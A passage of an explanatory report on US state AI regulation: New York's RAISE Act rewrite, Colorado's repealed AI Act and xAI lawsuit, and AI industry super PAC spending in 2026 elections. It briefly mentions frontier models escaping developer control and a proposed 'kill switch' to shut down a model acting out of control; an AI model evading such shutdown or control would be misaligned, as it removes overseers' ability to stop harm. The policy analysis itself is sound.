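| Deaths or serious injuries that count as mass harm | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
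| Maximum fines | 5 percent of training cost, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90th day after becoming law | 90th day after becoming law | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

### What the rewrite removed

Besides lowering the fines, the final law dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply. Its enforcement section, in the New York State Senate's S. 8828, provides only for fines, and it limits the attorney general's fines to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do either.

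The new revenue test changes which companies count as large. A startup that had raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million training a frontier model and sold almost nothing would have had the full set of duties under the passed text, but would have only the basic ones under the final law. City & State pointed out that many AI companies fit this description. It added that developers in countries such as China generally have lower revenue, and that the old test would have covered them too. MultiState says both tests cover the most advanced developers. That is probably right for the largest American companies, so the difference matters mainly for newer and foreign ones.

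The revenue test does have one advantage, since the final law sets no minimum computing cost. The passed text covered a model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, so as computing became cheaper, developers could eventually have trained very powerful models that the law didn't cover.

Hochul's changes also removed the rule on distilled models. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, often for much less money. The bill the legislature passed covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million. Under the final law, a distilled model is covered only if it crosses the 10^26-operation threshold itself. The earlier rule would have partly met Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left out dangerous small models, but New York removed it to match California.

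The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but applies it to fewer events. The bill the legislature passed defined an incident much as SB 1047 had, so a developer might have had to report a stolen model or a failure of its safety controls even if nobody was hurt. The final law uses definitions like those in SB 53, most of which require actual harm.

New York's final wording would therefore probably not have required a report of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's threshold. The Act as originally passed might have required one, though this would have been as open to dispute as under SB 1047. It would also have been in force by the time of the attack, but legislators delayed its start by more than nine months, to 2027.

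Hochul defended the changes mainly as a way to match California, which she told reporters made "all the sense in the world." Sharing definitions and documents with California saves companies work. But consistency is a weak reason for removing New York's release ban or cutting the fines, because a developer could have obeyed the ban without breaking any California rule, and a lower fine doesn't make a rule easier to follow.

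Vagueness was a better argument against the ban. The passed text never defined an "unreasonable" risk, so a developer could have faced a $10 million fine over a difficult judgment. But courts regularly decide whether people have acted reasonably, and legislators could have defined the term instead of deleting the ban.

### How each text treats a dangerous model

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a frontier model. In the company's tests, the model gives people with little training expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The safety team tries and fails to block this help, and the company concludes that releasing the model would create an unreasonable risk of mass deaths.

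The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred the developer from releasing the model. It also barred ordinary use inside the company, because its definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use. The developer could keep training and testing the model, and could release it later if new safeguards reduced the risk enough. If the developer released the model anyway, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $10 million and ask a court to stop the release. The ban did not depend on the company's own conclusion, so if its safety team wrongly judged the risk acceptable, the attorney general could still argue that the risk was unreasonable.

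Under the final law, the developer may be able to release the model. By the day of release, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must not make materially misleading statements about the danger.

If the company's own safety framework rules out releasing such a model, a release would violate the law, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million (0.05 percent of this company's annual revenue). If the framework allows the release, the Act does not forbid it. The company can also change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it keeps the model for internal use, it must send the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months.

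The ban would probably have mattered more in uncertain cases, when a company under pressure from competitors interprets mixed test results generously, than in clear ones. Few companies would publish evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and then release it anyway, because the damage to their reputation would be enormous and victims could still sue under other laws. The passed text let the attorney general challenge a company's interpretation of mixed results. Under the final law, the attorney general can mostly challenge only the company's documents, its public statements and any failure to follow its own framework.

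### What legislators kept or gained

The sponsors mainly won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul's proposal would have given developers 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The final law also requires a report when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Without this provision, a company could delay its report by keeping its internal investigation open.

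New York also gained an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state agency that supervises banks and insurers, with the power to make rules. Large developers must fund the office through fees, which the text passed by the legislature did not require and California does not charge. At least every two years, they must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

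Adopting California's text lowered the threshold for mass harm from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The new definition also covers models that escape their developer's control, but it is narrower on crimes. The bill the legislature passed included almost any serious crime a model might commit without meaningful human involvement, whereas the final law lists cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft.

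The sponsors also claimed the wording on safety plans as a victory. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California asks how they "approach" them. This gain may be small. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the frameworks required by the two states as identical. The difference in wording would matter most if the attorney general took a developer to court over a vague plan.

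### Victory or dilution

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". In the governor's press release, Bores made the narrower claim that it was the strongest AI *transparency* law. He also said the sponsors had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill. Bores had an interest in presenting the outcome as a win, because he was running for Congress and a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) had already announced it would target him.

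City & State called the same law watered down. The disagreement is mostly about whether to compare it with SB 53 or with the bill the legislature passed. The final law is much weaker than that bill, but it is stricter than SB 53 on deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, although it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. If Hochul's veto threat was serious, the sponsors' realistic alternatives were a copy of SB 53 or no law, and their compromise was better than either.

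But the passed text is the right comparison for judging whether state AI law is stable. Both chambers had approved it and the governor had signed it, so legislators were replacing an enacted law. By that standard, New York clearly weakened the RAISE Act before companies had to follow it. The sponsors' claim to have the country's strongest law was also soon outdated, because Illinois passed a frontier law in 2026 with the yearly audits that New York's legislators had dropped.

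OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final version, according to Andrews. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard but welcomed New York's alignment with California. The companies' support came after the release ban was removed, so it is little evidence that they would have accepted the original bill.

### Preparations for January 2027

New York spent late 2026 preparing to enforce the law. On September 21, Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DFS's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), Marc Gilman, who became its deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff were already working on the law, and DIGIT planned to hire more people over the following months.

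The state opened a registration portal on November 10, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state can act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson would not explain how. DFS has also issued filing guidance. Developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless they agree on another schedule with the office, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the default schedule, summaries for the first quarter of 2027 would be due at the end of April.

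On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the Act and other AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Her office was still recruiting lawyers for the unit later that month. In September, the office had urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Those workers must rely on protections in other laws because legislators removed those in the RAISE Act.

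Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University where more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems. The center will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks and could provide some of the outside scrutiny that the original bill's audits would have provided. But it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The original bill would have given auditors access to unredacted internal documents.

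The duties had not yet begun in November, so nobody could have violated them. But a developer can challenge a law before it takes effect, as xAI did when it sued over Colorado's Act.

Hochul now wants to make the law stricter. In September she said the state might require a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (Infobae, 2026) describes this as an emergency mechanism to isolate or shut down an advanced model that acts out of control. It would resemble the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 and go beyond anything in the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul weakened. She would probably need the legislature to pass it, because DIGIT's explicit power to add new duties covers only reporting and publication.

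## Colorado: an AI law postponed, then repealed before it took effect

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, before any company had to comply with it. The change came after two years of argument, one postponement and a federal lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on May 17, 2024, and its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Act was broader than New York's frontier law, which that state also rewrote before its duties had any practical effect.

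### What the 2024 Act required

The Act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, roughly meaning software that treats people worse because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make consequential decisions about people or are a substantial factor in them. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

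"Reasonable care" is vague, so the Act also listed specific tasks. If a company completed them, the law presumed it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. A deployer had to run a risk-management program, complete an impact assessment and check each system every year for discrimination. It also had to tell people when a high-risk system would help decide something about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible. Developers had to give deployers the documents needed for the impact assessments. A developer or deployer that discovered a system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

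The Act passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7. Some technology companies and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, urged Polis to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He signed it "with reservations" and told lawmakers he hoped it would further the conversation, "especially at the national level." Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) reports that he also urged the legislature to "fine tune the provisions" so the law would not hamper new technology.

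Polis signed Colorado's AI Act 21 months before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and left the changes he wanted to later legislatures. Everyone with an interest in the law therefore knew from the first day that the governor wanted it changed. Hochul, by contrast, secured agreement on her changes to New York's RAISE Act before she signed it.

### The failed amendments of 2025

By June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, had agreed to revise it. A state task force reported in February 2025, but its members agreed on only some of the changes. A reform bill, SB 25-318, then failed in the regular session, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado AI Law update* (2025).

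Polis, Weiser and Denver Mayor Mike Johnston asked legislators to at least delay the Act, but the session ended in May without even a delay (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Weiser's request matters because he alone could enforce the Act and would later have to defend it in court.

Polis called legislators back on August 21 for a special session, mainly to fill a budget shortfall of about $1 billion. He also put the AI Act on the agenda, citing "widespread agreement that changes need to be made" to lower its costs. In Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025), Rodriguez called the demands for changes "much ado about nothing" and said opponents now just wanted "to kill my policy." He also thought the subject was too messy for a short session.

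J.J. Ament of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, who was on the other side, made much the same complaint about timing. He told Colorado Politics (2025) that this kind of work needed far more time and more people with experience of the technology, and that small businesses could not afford what was coming. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora wrote to legislators that the Act would drive away companies and jobs and cost millions of dollars to implement, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

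Legislators introduced four competing bills, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Even Rodriguez, the Act's main defender, proposed rewriting it around transparency and disclosure in SB 25B-004, the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act". SB 25B-008 would have repealed the Act and relied on anti-discrimination rules that apply to any technology. One House bill would have limited the Act to employment and public safety, and another would have repealed nearly all of it.

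### Why the deal fell apart over liability

Negotiators nearly reached a deal on Rodriguez's bill, but the deal collapsed over who would pay when an AI system discriminated. The bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could have collected the full amount from either one.

Suppose a landlord uses a screening tool that wrongly rejects disabled renters, and a court awards one of them $100,000. The court finds the landlord 80 percent at fault and the toolmaker 20 percent. Under joint and several liability, the renter could collect all $100,000 from the toolmaker, which would then have to try to recover $80,000 from the landlord. This protects the renter better, particularly if the landlord is broke, but it can leave the toolmaker paying for the choices of a customer it doesn't control.

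Deployers had the opposite worry, because weaker liability for developers would have left deployers with more of the risk. A school or small business usually can't inspect the software it buys, and a large developer can write a contract that makes the customer cover any losses. Any clause that satisfied one group was therefore likely to lose the other's support, and legislators had six days to find a compromise.

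Lawmakers settled for a delay. The final version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The bill's title still included the phrase "increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) describes only a delay. The Senate gave final approval by 29–3 on August 26, 2025, as recorded in the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025), and Polis signed the bill two days later.

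The five-month delay gave legislators the whole 2026 session to change the Act before it took effect on June 30. Under the original date, it would have begun a few weeks into the session. Serena Oduro, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, wrote at the time in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) that industry now had another session in which to weaken the law or get it repealed.

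### Where the figure of 150 lobbyists comes from

The best-known number from the special session is the 150 lobbyists hired by the technology industry. It comes from an analysis of state records by the local news outlet Axios Denver. As Business Law Today quotes it, "more than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill". Amazon, major health care companies and a coalition of technology chief executives each hired more than one.

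*The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025), a newspaper column, slightly overstated the tech industry's presence by attributing all 150 lobbyists to it, and noted that they outnumbered Colorado's 100 legislators. Health care companies were mostly worried as users of AI, and some of the organizations may have wanted to keep the Act. The count also doesn't measure spending, since one lobbyist can follow a bill for several clients.

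Even so, 150 lobbyists is an unusually large number for one bill in a six-day session. Consumer groups and unions lobbied too, but they probably had fewer resources than the other side.

### xAI's lawsuit and the agreed pause

In April 2026, less than three months before the Act was due to take effect, xAI sued Weiser to block it. xAI argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act", so the First Amendment barred the state from making the company change its training data and instructions, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

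The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate claimed that the Act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The motion appears to have been the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 order to challenge such laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

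On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint motion in which the parties had agreed to "temporarily stay enforcement" (Chung, *Minute Order*, 2026). He applied a test that courts use for pausing a case, which weighs convenience, burden and the public interest. He did not consider whether the Act was constitutional. Scace (2026) writes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court issued a temporary restraining order, but the docket contains no such order. To get one, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

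So "stay" is the right word, and Colorado agreed to it. But the order goes further than the word suggests:

- It forbids Weiser even to open an investigation.
- It protects every company, although Jenner & Block had described the agreement as a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI.
- As worded, it stops the state from ever punishing what a company did during the pause, even if Colorado wins the case.
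- It applies to any law that replaced or amended the Act in the same session. The order therefore suspended enforcement of SB 26-189 four days before anyone introduced the bill.

No court had ruled on the 2024 Act's validity when the legislature replaced it.

### The replacement bill

Work on the replacement began before the lawsuit. In March 2026, a working group on AI policy published a draft, which Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* compares with the 2024 Act. The draft already used the new law's central term, "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), and included several of the law's details, such as a three-year duty to keep records and a combined notice for people refused credit.

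Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it 13 days later. The bill passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), much wider margins than the 2024 Act received. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor, and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the 2024 Act in the House, co-sponsored the bill that repealed it.

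The witness list for the Senate's only hearing with testimony, on May 5, included no outright opponents. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition, the hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters. The witnesses who asked for amendments were also a mixed group, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a communications workers' union, Consumer Reports and Oduro.

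The sponsors described the bill as an update to the state's framework. Senate President James Coleman, another lead sponsor, said it reflected "years of work" and was reasonable for businesses to comply with, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The bill uses the phrase "repeal and reenact, with amendments", which fits both an update and a repeal, so the duties are a better guide to which one it is.

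### The 2024 and 2026 laws compared

The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's original Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), with its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (signed 2024, never in effect) | SB 26-189 (effective January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Software that materially influences a consequential decision |
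| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No duty in this law; other anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk program, impact assessment and yearly review | Required of deployers | None |
| Public statement about systems in use or on sale | Required of both | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
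| Developer's documents for deployers | Yes, including material for impact assessments | Yes, covering intended uses, training data, known limits and major updates |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Statement of the principal reasons | Description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
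| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defense for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognized risk framework | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |
| Sharing of liability | No rule | By relative fault |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

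The 2026 law keeps most individual rights but removes nearly all of the duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a large employer uses software to rank applicants, and the software rejects 75 percent of the women and 60 percent of equally qualified men. Under the 2026 law, each rejected woman can find out that software influenced the decision, correct her data and ask for a human to review it. But she sees only her own case, and the pattern shows up only when someone compares the two groups. The 2024 Act would have required the employer to make that comparison through impact assessments and yearly reviews, and to tell the state if it found discrimination.

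The discrimination remains illegal. Complying with SB 26-189 is not a defense against a claim under Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, and neither is the fact that a computer made the recommendation. The applicant can still sue, but she or her lawyer would have to find the pattern of discrimination.

The new law also weakens the requirement for human review. The old law required review where technically feasible, which it almost always is, because a person can nearly always reread an application. The new law requires it only where "commercially reasonable", which lets a company consider the cost. The new law does set a real standard for the reviews that take place, since the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

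Compared with the 2024 Act, the new law also adds or expands accommodations for health care organizations, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices (Holland & Knight, 2026). Most health care organizations, for example, are exempt from the main duties except when they hire people. General chatbots fall outside the law if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. That exclusion could cover much of what xAI sells.

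The 2026 law settles the liability dispute that caused the 2025 deal to fail. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. In the example of the renter, the developer would ordinarily owe $20,000. In return for the limit on developers' liability, a contract can no longer make deployers pay for a developer's own discriminatory acts. The compromise gives the renter less security, but it protects developers and deployers from each other's mistakes.

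The right to cure gives companies a grace period. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing. He doesn't have to wait if the violation was knowing or repeated. The provision expires on January 1, 2030, which will make the law stricter unless legislators act, so the industry has a reason to lobby against the expiration before then.

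Enforcement will be a small operation. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

### Why Colorado repealed its law

Polis and business groups say the 2024 Act was unworkable. At the signing of SB 26-189, Polis said he was "so excited to lower the cost of doing business in Colorado" (Axios, 2026). Part of this explanation is well supported. Polis had raised his objections before the special session's lobbying, the lawsuit or the federal order. Weiser, who had no obvious reason to want a weaker law, asked for a delay. Rodriguez agreed to revisions within a month.

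But the costs were predictions, since no company ever had to comply. The claim that the law was unworkable also doesn't explain every deletion. It could justify simpler impact assessments or an exemption for small firms, but it is hard to see why a company would find it unworkable to tell the attorney general when it discovers that its software is discriminating.

Rodriguez and Oduro blamed industry pressure. Lobbying on that scale must have had some effect, but the industry's record in 2025 was mixed. The bills to repeal most of the Act all failed, and its opponents got a five-month delay. Business groups had more influence in 2026, when the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said it had defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed that session. Still, the Chamber wanted SB 26-189 amended, and the ACLU supported the bill. The ACLU may have considered it good policy or feared something worse. Either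 explanation could also apply to Rodriguez, who sponsored the repeal nine months after saying "much ado about nothing."

Federal pressure may have helped the bill pass in under two weeks, since legislators introduced it one week after the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit. But the lawsuit can't have produced the working group's draft, which was published in March, before xAI sued. Trump's order came before the draft and could have influenced it, although Colorado officials had been asking for changes since 2024. The new law also drops the duty to prevent discrimination, which xAI had attacked most directly. Legislators may have dropped it to strengthen the state's position in court, but business groups had also wanted it removed all along.

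The long wait before the effective date gave the other pressures more time to work. Colorado's legislature met in two regular sessions and two special sessions between the Act's signing and its planned start in June 2026. California's SB 53, by contrast, took effect three months after Newsom signed it, before the legislature met again. If Colorado had kept its original date, the Act would have been in force when the working group published its draft, and legislators would have had to take rights away from people who already had them. They might have repealed the Act anyway, since the delay only gave them the opportunity.

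The order of events can rule out some explanations, such as that a lawsuit scared Colorado into writing a new law from scratch, but it can't show how much each cause contributed when they all pushed in the same direction. Most plausibly, a governor who never liked the Act and a long delay made some rewrite likely, while lobbying did more to decide which duties were removed. The evidence about lobbying's role is weaker because the negotiations over the final terms were mostly private.

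### Rules and litigation since May 2026

SB 26-189 required the attorney general to write rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed its first draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also implement a separate 2026 chatbot law, which among other things requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI.

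A revised draft on October 6 restored some of what the legislature had removed. Companies would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, as they would have under the 2024 Act, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). If a manager saw a tool's score and then made the decision it indicated, the state would presume that the tool had materially influenced the decision. An employer could rebut this presumption, but interviewing every candidate would not be enough. Without such a rule, a company could avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

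Businesses objected that the presumption went beyond the statute and again asked for more time. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions, a reasonable concern because Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules. At the hearing on October 26, consumer advocates also warned against changes that could weaken the new rights, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

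The Department of Law adopted the rules on November 19 without granting the extra year. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules extend the law to debt collection and loan servicing. They also require a company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable to support that claim with specific evidence. The next day, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that the new law was narrower than the "never implemented" Act but still significant for the companies it covers.

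Adopting the rules also restarted the lawsuit. Under Chung's order, xAI has 28 days from final adoption to ask for an injunction, which would be December 17 if the count began on November 19. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that xAI may decide not to file. The order doesn't cover that case, so the state might have to ask the court to lift the pause. If xAI does file, the pause lasts until 14 days after the ruling, and the judge has no deadline to rule. The law's duties will begin on January 1, 2027, but unless the court acts before then, the only official who can enforce them will not be allowed to open an investigation.

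## Super PAC money and the 2026 elections

The lobbying in Denver targeted sitting legislators, but from August 2025, AI companies and their investors also tried to influence elections. They gave mostly to super PACs, which are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks focused on congressional races, while Meta focused on state races.

Super PAC money can help replace legislators who would defend a state AI law, and it may make others reluctant to write one.

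### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. It launched in August 2025, soon after the US Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Two of the group's backers, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had supported the moratorium, according to Fortune (2025).

The network has a main committee and an affiliate for each party. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in technology writer Molly White's political spending tracker, shows the main committee funding Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The same donors can thus help candidates in both parties. The network copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. It made a late addition, Building the Future, which began running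 ads for supporters of data centers in October 2026.

Another affiliate, Build American AI, runs issue ads. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It had about $50 million in August 2026 and planned a campaign in favor of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

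Four people supplied nearly all the money that the super PACs reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Together they gave $75 million of the roughly $81 million that Citation Needed counted. The network claimed more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that total also includes affiliated groups.

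### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists three super PACs under Public First Action: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

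The AI company Anthropic is the parent group's best-known donor. Announcing a first gift of $20 million in February, Anthropic (2026) said the group would oppose federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and argued that transparency rules were no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe, a power similar to the one that Newsom vetoed and Hochul negotiated away. Critics suspect that these policies would help Anthropic's business, but Anthropic says they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

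Anthropic says the nonprofit can't use either gift to influence an election, but Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first as money to back candidates. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

It's hard to check who those other donors are. By the end of September 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which pays for the network's Democratic ads, had raised $20.7 million, about three-quarters of it ($15.4 million) from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Public First Action can keep its donors secret, an arrangement that Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized. Some Anthropic employees gave openly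 to the super PACs, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Carson told the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday carried, that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

### Meta's state committees

Meta's donations targeted state legislatures. In September 2025 it gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, a committee that can work in several states. The same year it gave $20 million to a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) describes both gifts, although only the second was specifically for California.

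Meta's public policy vice president, Brian Rice, cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" as the company's reason, according to Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level*. Meta later added one committee for Republicans, Forge the Future Project, and one for Democrats, Making Our Tomorrow. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* points out that state races are relatively cheap, so $65 million could have paid for a lot of campaigning.

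The committees refunded $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in 2026 for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign his bill. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" at the time. According to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), the network released its first ads against him in December.

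Two months later, Public First joined in. By February 19, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 for him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sums grew far larger before the Democratic primary on June 23.

The totals against him agree closely. Citation Needed has $8.2 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, has more than $8.1 million. The totals for him vary more:

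- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million after the vote.
- Transformer's tracker, which draws on federal filings up to December 1, has $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC alone.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, has $19 million from all the super PACs that favored AI safety rules. That figure may include about $3.5 million that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged.

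By any of these counts, Bores's supporters far outspent Leading the Future, but he finished second. Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39 percent of the vote.

Lasher's win was hardly a victory for the AI industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from the "two big AI companies". Carson had told the Associated Press before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." Carson had an interest in saying this, having been on the side that spent $15 million backing Lasher's opponent, but Lasher's record supports the claim.

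It isn't clear that the attack ads caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the expected winner. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, but Weigel's reporting from November 2025 also suggests that the attack raised Bores's profile. But the money the attack attracted also gave opponents something to use against him. Jack Schlossberg, who came third, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

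The race could not have changed state law, because members of Congress have no vote in Albany. New York continued preparing to enforce the RAISE Act after Bores lost. But the Assembly has lost the Act's sponsor. After the November election, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) described Bores as a former New York lawmaker.

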